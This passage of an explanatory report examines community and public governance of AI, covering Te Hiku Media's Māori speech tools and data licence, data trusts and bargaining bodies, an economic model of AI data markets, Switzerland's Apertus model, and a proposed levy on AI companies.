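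A speech recogniser learns from recordings paired with the correct text. Te Hiku first explained the project to elders and recorded them reading phrases aloud, then invited everyone else. It offered $5,000 to the group that submitted the most recordings, and dance troupes and canoe-racing teams competed for it, according to MIT Technology Review's *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people* (2022). One teacher recorded 4,000 phrases. The campaign collected 310 hours of speech in ten days. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* reports that more than 2,500 people signed up, so the average contribution was about seven minutes. Te Hiku promised to look after the recordings while the speakers kept ownership of them.

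The station used the data to build a transcription service called Kaituhi, a synthetic Māori voice and a pronunciation practice app called Rongo. Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, report that the recogniser's training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000, while its word error rate fell from 27 to 10 percent on Te Hiku's own test. Some of that improvement came from a newer model design. *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) reports more recent accuracy of 92 percent for Māori and 82 percent for bilingual speech.

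Te Hiku checks more than a model's error rate before releasing it. In the Far North, native speakers pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakarongo* ("listen") sounds like "hakarongo", but the spelling stays the same. One new version made fewer errors overall but began to misspell such words, turning *whakamua* ("forward") into the meaningless "haka mua". The team suspected that 930 hours of added English speech had taught the model to write every "h" sound as "h". Te Hiku's language specialists held back the release, though a company that judged the model only by its average error rate might have gone ahead. Engineers fixed the problem before release, partly by adding about 90 hours of recordings with more regional variety.

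### What the licence allows

Te Hiku's terms are called the Kaitiakitanga License, after the Māori word for guardianship. Te Hiku acts as the data's guardian, not its owner, and manages the data and the tools made from it according to Māori custom. Any benefit must go to the people the data came from. Te Hiku doesn't publish the data openly and considers each request for access individually.

Te Hiku Media's data terms vary by tool. Under its *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, people who send recordings through its speech tools remain the guardians of those recordings and choose whether Te Hiku may use them to improve the service. With the Rongo app, Te Hiku becomes the guardian of whatever users share and may train its models on it, but only for purposes that fit Māori custom and support the Māori language.

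Technology companies have tried to buy the rights to Te Hiku's data, and it has refused. Gazibara's *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights* quotes Peter-Lucas Jones of Te Hiku, who recalled that the authorities had beaten the language out of his grandparents' generation and said "now they want to sell our language back to us as a service". Te Hiku also has an economic reason not to open its archive. Most Māori lack the resources to build products from open data, so opening it would mainly help companies that already have them. Tarkowski and Valdelli described this problem, the Paradox of Open, for Wikipedia.

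Te Hiku also has a commercial interest here. When it spoke out against Lionbridge, a US translation company seeking voice recordings, the Māori commentator Karaitiana Taiuru, who admires its work, noted that Te Hiku had a conflict of interest. Refusing to sell also can't stop other companies from building Māori speech tools. OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper, transcribes Māori, and Te Hiku has published a critique that presents Whisper as a case of colonisation.

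A closed archive resembles defensive enclosure, but Törbel's villagers also kept outsiders off their pasture. The difference depends on whether the people who control access answer to the community that relies on the resource. Common Voice, a project in which volunteers record speech in many languages, puts its recordings in the public domain, so any researcher or company can use them. Outsiders have to ask Te Hiku for access, and its small team can't answer everyone. The team gives priority to Indigenous communities and their supporters, according to Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022).

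Licensing didn't pay for any of Te Hiku's work. *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (Mahelona, 2022) lists $15 million in funding and traces the money for the speech research to a Māori treaty claim over radio spectrum. The government also funds Papa Reo, a seven-year programme to help smaller Indigenous language communities build their own tools (The IBR, *Teaching the machines to speak*). Te Hiku is therefore good evidence that a community can control its data and build useful AI with it, but not that selling access could cover the cost.

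### Te Hiku by Ostrom's principles

1. Clear boundaries are mostly in place. The five tribes are easy to identify, but people from all over New Zealand recorded phrases, so the contributors are a wider group than the owners.
2. The rules suit local conditions, as the decision about "wh" shows. Users are supposed to return benefits to the community, though the licence has no formula for how much.
3. Some of the people affected have a say. Trustees represent the five tribes, and elders and other native speakers met in 2013 to confirm the station's purpose. A contributor from another tribe has no comparable voice.
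4. Monitoring works well inside the organisation, where language specialists check both the data and the models. Te Hiku can't inspect what other companies train on.
5. Graduated penalties are the weakest point. Te Hiku can refuse access or end it, but its 2022 article describes nothing milder.
6. Members can raise disputes in person with trustees and elders, which is quick and cheap. A dispute with a foreign company would probably require a lawsuit.
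7. The state recognises the group's right to organise. It funds the work, and a government laboratory uses the Kaitiakitanga License by default for Māori cultural content, according to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*.
8. Te Hiku is part of a larger system. New Zealand had 21 tribal radio stations in 2021, and they share an app in which each station controls its own material.

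Te Hiku does better on these principles than Reddit or X, and about as well as Wikipedia does among its editors. But it had advantages that few online groups share, including tribal institutions much older than the station and nearly three decades of local trust before it began the AI project.

### Trusts, cooperatives and bargaining bodies

People who have no existing organisation, such as a tribe or a radio station, to hold or license their data would need to create one. The main proposals differ in how much control contributors give up.

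| | Data trust | Data cooperative | Collective bargaining body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the rights | A trustee, to whom contributors transfer control | The members, through an organisation they own | Usually each member, who authorises the body to license their work |
| Whose interests bind the manager | The beneficiaries', under a legal duty | The members', who vote and share any surplus | The members', within the authority they have given |
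| How a member leaves | By moving to another trust with different terms | By closing an account, as at a credit union | By withdrawing authority, though existing licences may continue |

Collective bargaining has the best-established examples, such as ASCAP, which licenses music for many songwriters and publishers. MIDATA, a small working cooperative that began in Switzerland in 2015, lets people store health data and choose which research projects may use it. Te Hiku is close to a data trust, since trustees oversee data for the five tribes, but its contributors don't have the choice of rival trusts that the theory calls for.

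Garrido-Merchán's taxonomy helps show what each form lacks. It is a grid of Ostrom's eight principles against five kinds of AI resource: data, computing, models, shared knowledge such as benchmarks, and energy. Data trusts do well on clear boundaries, legal recognition and settling disputes, but their members may have little say unless they can instruct the trustee. Cooperatives do well on giving members a say and on matching what people contribute to what they receive, but large ones struggle to monitor their members and usually lack the computing power to use the data.

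Graduated penalties are among the least developed parts of the grid, because most of these bodies can only expel someone or do nothing. Garrido-Merchán also argues that a body that controls only one resource is fragile, since a company can take its output and enclose it at another stage. Te Hiku fits this argument, because it controls its models and websites as well as its recordings. However, the scores are Garrido-Merchán's own judgements, and the examples for trusts and cooperatives are academic proposals, not operating organisations.

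### An economic case for an intermediary

Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani (2026), in *Market Design for AI*, ask whether creators would do better if AI companies could take their work for free, if every creator had a strict right to refuse, or if an intermediary sold the work for them. Their model makes these assumptions:

- A question has one best answer, and each creator's work is an estimate of it. More precise work takes more effort, and the cost rises with the square of the precision.
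- Creators' errors overlap, because people writing about the same subject tend to make similar mistakes.
- A single AI company sets the price per unit of precision, buys the work and combines it into a better estimate.
- Creators can sell only to that company and have no other reason to create.

If the company can take the work for free, creators earn nothing and so produce nothing. This follows from the assumption that people create only for pay, which Wikipedia's unpaid editors contradict. A smaller effect is plausible for people who create for a living.

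With strict property rights, the company has to pay, and the model assumes that negotiating costs nothing. If N creators each choose precision k and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the combined answer is worth

K = Nk / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Suppose there are ten creators, their errors don't overlap, and precision k costs each of them k²/2. The combined answer is worth 10k, and society does best when everyone chooses k = 1. But a creator who is paid p per unit of precision will choose k = p, so the company pays 10p² for an answer worth 10p. Its profit is highest at a price of 0.5, where the answer is worth 5 instead of 10. If the creators' errors have a correlation of one third, the company's best price falls to 0.125, and the answer is again worth half what it would be at the social optimum.

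Farboodi and colleagues blame this shortfall on both the overlap and the company's market power, but their equations support only market power as the cause. Overlap lowers the price and the ideal amount of effort in the same proportion, so output is half the ideal whether or not there is overlap. If the price rose to the value that one more unit of precision adds to the combined answer, creators would make the ideal effort at any level of overlap. This strengthens the case for creators to bargain together, because the problem is a single powerful buyer.

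In a second version of the model, some creators follow conventional opinion more closely than others. Original creators make about half the ideal effort, while the most conventional make roughly 79 percent of it. Original creators lose more because extra effort would have been most worthwhile on their work, not because the company pays less per unit for it. Farboodi and colleagues also expect original creators to leave the market and AI models to decline as a result, but they have not yet proved this.

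Farboodi and colleagues propose an intermediary that would license many creators' work together, as ASCAP does for music. It would set a minimum price and charge AI companies a large fixed fee for access, plus a low fee for each additional piece of data. It would also take a small percentage of the revenue from popular work to pay a bonus for originality. Conventional creators could outvote the others and abolish the bonus, so the researchers are considering giving more votes to people whose work is more unusual. They have neither solved nor simulated this part of the model, and they assume that the intermediary knows how original each work is. Judging originality in practice could cause continual disputes.

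### Bargaining together and competition law

Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, make a similar proposal on different grounds. They argue that AI will worsen the undersupply of new information because it makes value easier to extract from anything public, and most of that value goes to whoever has the capital to exploit it. They want journalists, researchers, artists and online communities to pool their data and appoint representatives to negotiate with AI companies over payment, permitted uses and reporting.

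Competition law is an obstacle because a group that sets a common price can look like a cartel, even if the buyer is far larger than all the group's members combined. Vincent and colleagues therefore ask the US Federal Trade Commission and Justice Department to state that such groups are lawful, or to create a "safe harbor" for them. They add that US states may be able to protect some groups. Farboodi and colleagues think their intermediary would probably need an exemption written into law, like those that comparable copyright schemes generally have.

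Standard contracts could reduce the risk that a bargaining group overcharges universities and small developers. Vincent's Data Leverage Newsletter post *Almost Everybody -- Including Both Data Creators and AI Companies -- Stands to Benefit* suggests a contract that makes data free for academic research in return for credit. An exemption could require groups to offer such terms.

### Copied data, small shares and separate deals

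A steward can't recall data that a company has already used for training. Vincent accepts this in the post and suggests that the group sell a continuing supply of data, which it can stop. This suits news better than a finished archive. Another possibility is federated learning, in which the data's holders train a shared model on their own computers and send the developer only the changes to the model. The developer never receives the data, but it keeps what the model has learned from it. Te Hiku avoided the problem by not handing over its archive.

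Payments may also be very small if a group has as many members as Reddit has users, though a licence worth $10 million a year would pay 50,000 writers $200 each. A group can instead spend the money together or bargain for something other than money. The people who gave Te Hiku seven minutes of speech got tools in their own language, which none of them could have bought with a share of a licence fee. This works for a group with a common purpose but does little for freelance writers who need the income.

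Large contributors may prefer to make their own deals, as News Corp did with OpenAI. Suppose ten publishers could get 100 from an AI company by bargaining together. If they separated, the largest could get 30 alone and the other nine could get 50 between them. An equal split would give the largest only 10, so it would leave. If it received 35, the others would share 65, and everyone would be better off than they would be apart. Paying members by contribution can therefore keep a group together as long as bargaining jointly raises the total. Farboodi and colleagues' originality bonus would make this harder, because it takes money from the popular creators who have the most to gain by leaving. Farboodi and colleagues leave open whether the law should make membership compulsory. Compulsory membership would stop defections, but it would also remove the ability to leave, which is a member's main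 protection against a bad manager.

Even a united group can lose its bargaining power if other people share similar data freely. In an example from Vincent's post, writers form a collective and begin negotiating with an AI company just as researchers release a large set of free textbooks on the same subjects. The company trains on the textbooks, and the price of the writers' work falls to zero. Vincent doesn't want to restrict such gifts, and thinks any rule that made Wikipedia unlawful would probably be bad. He proposes a public list of everything that is free for training, so that a group can check whether its data is scarce before spending money on a negotiation.

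## Publicly owned AI and computing

Writers who pool their data may be able to bargain over it, but few such groups could afford to train a large AI model. Governments can, and some have begun to. *Public AI* means AI models or computing that a public body funds, owns or controls for general use. One of the most complete examples is Apertus, a language model that Swiss public institutions released in September 2025.

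### How Switzerland built Apertus

Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). The Swiss government funded the work, according to *Apertus* (2025), an announcement by USI, the university in Lugano. The universities' governing body gave the wider research programme 20 million francs (about $25 million), on top of time on CSCS's supercomputer, Alps.

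*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes two versions of a language model, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The team trained them on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 1,811 languages. About 40 percent of the text was in languages other than English. Training the larger model took about 6 million hours of chip time, which would cost about $12 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

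Developers who respect robots.txt usually follow the version in force on the day a crawler visits, so if a newspaper began refusing AI crawlers in 2024, copies of its articles from 2019 may stay in a dataset. The Apertus team applied later refusals to earlier copies. It checked the January 2025 robots.txt files of the million English and the million non-English domains that supplied the most text. If a site blocked AI crawlers, the team removed the blocked text from all its data going back to 2013. This removed about 8 percent of the English tokens and 4 percent of the multilingual ones.

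The method still takes a lack of objection as consent. The team kept a site's text if they had no robots.txt file for that site, or if the site began blocking crawlers after January 2025.

To keep the model from reciting its sources, the team left about 2 percent of the tokens out of the calculation that adjusts the model's weights. The model never learned to predict those tokens, so its output tends to depart from the original when it reproduces a passage. This worked well even for passages that appeared 128 times in the training text. However, a model that can't recite an article may still answer questions that people would otherwise have read the article to answer.

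Many companies, including Meta with Llama and Alibaba with Qwen, publish a model's weights but not its training data. The Apertus team published its model's weights along with the training code, intermediate versions of the model and the scripts that rebuild the dataset. The licence lets anyone use Apertus commercially.

### Performance and use

Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested the models before the extra training that turns them into chatbots. The table compares the larger Apertus model's scores, in percent, with those of models from Meta, Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit that also publishes its data.

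| | Apertus 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language understanding, average of six tests | 67.5 | 67.3 | 69.8 | 67.7 |
| Factual knowledge, average of seven tests | 58.9 | 66.7 | 72.5 | 62.0 |
| Questions about Switzerland | 60.2 | 68.6 | 72.7 | 62.4 |

Apertus understood language about as well as the others but knew fewer facts, even about Switzerland. It did better on some multilingual tests and scored highest of all the models on one that measures common sense in several languages. The companies' models in this comparison were ones they gave away, which were weaker than their best commercial services. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that builds products with Apertus, estimates that at launch it was about two years behind the best US models, according to Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (2026).

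Apertus 1.5, released on 24 July 2026, accepts images and audio and has an optional reasoning mode. Artificialy often prefers Apertus for translation but finds it weaker than other downloadable models at tasks with several steps, such as comparing and booking flights. Liip, a Zurich web agency, found that version 1.5 follows instructions better than its predecessor but still makes too many statements that its sources don't support, and hasn't used it for clients. Apertus 2.0 is due in 2027, according to the official roadmap.

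Downloads of Apertus had passed four million by early September 2026 and six million by late October, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss AI is forging a different path from US and Chinese giants*. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one developer may download a model many times. The project's community lead knew of at least 70 outside deployments in September. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate government documents, including those of its migration office, without sending them to a commercial provider. CSCS (2026) reports that journalists at the Basel news site Bajour use Apertus to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts and find politicians who have contradicted themselves.

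Most people can't run a model with 70 billion parameters at home, but they can chat with Apertus through the Public AI Inference Utility, a website run by the non-profit Public AI. Public AI lists Amazon Web Services and Intel among the partners that supply models and computing, so public access to Apertus depends partly on private companies. CSCS runs a separate service for Swiss academics, and the telecoms company Swisscom hosts the model for businesses.

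In September 2026 the Swiss company Proton agreed to give the Apertus researchers feedback that users of its AI assistant, Lumo, choose to share, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026). Commercial assistants collect such feedback for their owners, but under this agreement it goes to researchers who publish the resulting model. Publishing the model doesn't make the feedback itself public.

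### Four meanings of "public"

People who call an AI project public may mean that taxpayers fund it, that a public body owns it, that anyone may download the result, or that citizens can change its rules. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, Llama and Qwen are open releases from private companies, and a government could pay for a model, own it and keep it secret.

| | Public funding | Public ownership | Open release | Democratic control |
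|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Yes | Yes, by federal institutions | Yes | Indirect, through elected governments |
| US National AI Research Resource | Partly, with company donations | Mixed: public supercomputers and company clouds | Depends on the project | Indirect, through Congress and federal agencies |
| EuroHPC's AI factories | Mostly | Mostly, shared with host institutions | Depends on the user | Indirect, through the EU and national governments |
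| Mosaic | No budget in its launch announcement | None: members keep what they own | Planned | Members only, with no central leadership |

The US National AI Research Resource gives researchers access to computing, data and models. In 2023 a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years. The pilot that began in January 2024 was much smaller and relied partly on donations from companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. In 2025 the National Science Foundation, which leads the project, invited proposals to run a permanent version.

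EuroHPC, a partnership of the EU, European countries and industry, has about €7 billion for supercomputing from 2021 to 2027. By October 2025 it had chosen 19 AI factories, centres where start-ups and small companies can apply for free computing time. Garrido-Merchán counts both the US and the European programmes as pooled computing. Computing time is rival, so somebody has to decide who gets it. But users can generally keep the models they make with it private, so publicly owned computers may produce private goods.

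Mosaic is a consortium of organisations that look after shared knowledge or build public AI. It formed to carry out the plan that Tarkowski and Valdelli proposed for Wikipedia, and launched on 25 July 2026 at Wikimania, the Wikimedia movement's annual conference. It has no computers to share. Open Future's *Launch of Mosaic* (2026) describes plans for small open models that show where their information comes from, joint negotiation with AI developers, and public education about AI. Supporters at the launch asked for a clearer account of what Mosaic would achieve.

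Like the Philippine irrigators' federation, Mosaic brings existing groups together without replacing them. But its members only have to sign a statement of intent, while the irrigators owed regular work. Mosaic may therefore struggle to fund anything expensive.

Democratic control is the weakest of the four in all these programmes. The Apertus team wrote a charter of eleven principles for how the model should behave, then surveyed 163 Swiss residents about it. Among those who took a side, at least 92 percent agreed with each principle. That shows broad support for ideas such as preventing harm, but the residents were approving a text that others had written. The team then used Alibaba's Qwen model to score possible answers on controversial subjects against the charter, and trained Apertus on the scores.

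### What a public option could do

Supporters of public AI argue that it returns something to the people whose writing trained the models. Apertus was trained on text from all over the world, and anyone may use it. This matters most to speakers of small languages such as Romansh, which commercial developers have little reason to serve. Like Te Hiku's contributors, the people whose writing trained Apertus receive a tool instead of money, but they have much less say in what the tool is for.

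A public model may also limit the power of private owners, who can raise prices or withdraw a service that people have come to depend on. If a company's assistant is worth 100 a month to someone with no alternative, the company could charge almost 100. Suppose a public assistant is worth 60 to that person and costs 10 to use. The person can gain 50 from it, so the company can charge at most 50. If the public assistant falls behind and is worth only 30, the company can charge up to 80.

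A public option can therefore help people who never use it, even if it isn't the best model, but its effect weakens as it falls further behind the best ones. Competition between companies also limits prices, so a public model adds most where that competition is weak, or where users fear losing access to every foreign provider at once. Antoine Bosselut, who co-leads the project, told Swissinfo that US developers could cut Switzerland off overnight. Ticino could keep using its copy of Apertus if that happened.

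### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that Switzerland can't match what companies such as Anthropic spend on computing. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over books was about 60 times the Swiss programme's grant. Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich, who also co-leads the project, replies that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". A canton doesn't need a frontier model for private translation into Italian, for example.

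Even a modest model uses resources that others want. Apertus takes up a significant share of Switzerland's public computing, and the project's community lead acknowledges that people disagree about this. Other research groups can't use the hours on the Alps supercomputer that go to Apertus.

Governments also have a reason to let somebody else pay for a freely released model. Suppose a model costs 25 to build and is worth 10 to each of ten countries. Together they would gain 75 from building it, but any country that built it alone would lose 15. This is an ordinary case of undersupply, and the usual solution is to share the cost, as EuroHPC's members do for supercomputers.

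Another objection is that public models will always be out of date. Apertus was two years behind at launch. Differences in money, computing and experience seem likely causes, along with the licensed and undisclosed data that commercial developers can use. Publishing its weights can't explain the gap, since Meta and Alibaba published theirs too, and their models of similar size scored higher on factual knowledge. Respecting opt-outs probably explains little of it, since small models trained without the sites that opted out lost almost no general knowledge.

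The models that companies give away are a harder problem for Apertus. Ticino could run one on its own machines, also for free, and the company couldn't take that copy back. But the company could stop releasing new versions, and it wouldn't have to disclose its training data. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, a national research programme, says it chose Apertus as one base for its Southeast Asian models because researchers need to know exactly what data went in. That is a good reason for a research programme, but it may not matter to an office that only wants accurate translations.

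Governments may also misuse a model they control. A ministry could press the developers to soften answers about its own record, or a new government could cut the budget. Publishing the data and code makes interference easier to detect and lets outsiders continue from the last version they trust, though they would need a lot of computing power to keep it current. Public support can also lapse, as it did for the EU's Mastodon server.

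Finally, Google and OpenAI are allowed to use Apertus on the same terms as a village school, which is another example of the Paradox of Open. This leaves the school with no less, and the companies probably have little use for a weaker model, though its methods and data tools might help them. A different licence could require very large companies to pay or share their improvements. That would recover some value, but it would make the model less open, and the developers would have to detect violations.

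### A levy on AI companies

Governments could tax AI companies instead of building models themselves, and give the money to the people and institutions that produce shared knowledge. In *Beyond AI and Copyright* (2025), Paul Keller of Open Future proposes a levy on commercial AI systems trained on publicly available information. The proceeds would support creators, public-service media, libraries and museums, open platforms such as Wikipedia, and public AI.

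If AI companies sold $20 billion of services a year in the countries that adopted a 1 percent levy, it would raise $200 million a year, about as much as the Wikimedia Foundation's annual revenue. Nobody would have to prove whose article had influenced which answer, or find millions of writers and ask their permission. If the levy applied only to commercial revenue, archives and university researchers could keep copying web pages for free, whereas having to pay for crawling would be much harder on them.

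The levy is meant to pay for new work that might otherwise go undone. Unlike the charge on Hardin's pasture, it isn't meant to reduce use.

Money from the levy could pay for reporters and servers, but it couldn't make programmers ask their questions in public again, and volunteers may resent a site that starts earning money from their answers. Someone would also have to divide the money. Large publishers can afford to lobby for a share, while people who answer questions on a small forum probably can't. AI companies would also raise their prices to cover some of the levy.

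### Public ownership and levies under the four questions

Public ownership and a levy would change different answers in the four-question test. Under an open licence, people share a public model as well as the knowledge that went into it, whereas a levy gives them a shared fund and leaves the models private.

Neither a public model nor a levy removes the scarcity of computing power and people's time. A public model uses computing power and its builders' time, and its website can still become crowded. A levy can pay for more servers and paid editors, but each editor's time is still limited.

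Public models and a levy differ most in who can deny others access. Nobody can withdraw a version of Apertus that people have already downloaded, though whoever runs a public chat service can close an account. Under a levy, AI companies could still raise prices or refuse customers. Spending part of the levy on public models, as Keller suggests, would address this.

Neither policy automatically lets contributors change the rules. Swiss institutions decide how to train the next Apertus, although anyone can alter their own copy. Under a levy, legislators would set the rate and somebody would have to govern the fund. If elected Wikipedia editors or forum moderators had seats on its board, contributors would have some control over the money. The nearest equivalent for Apertus is its charter, which the Swiss AI Initiative plans to open to revision by other institutions and the public.
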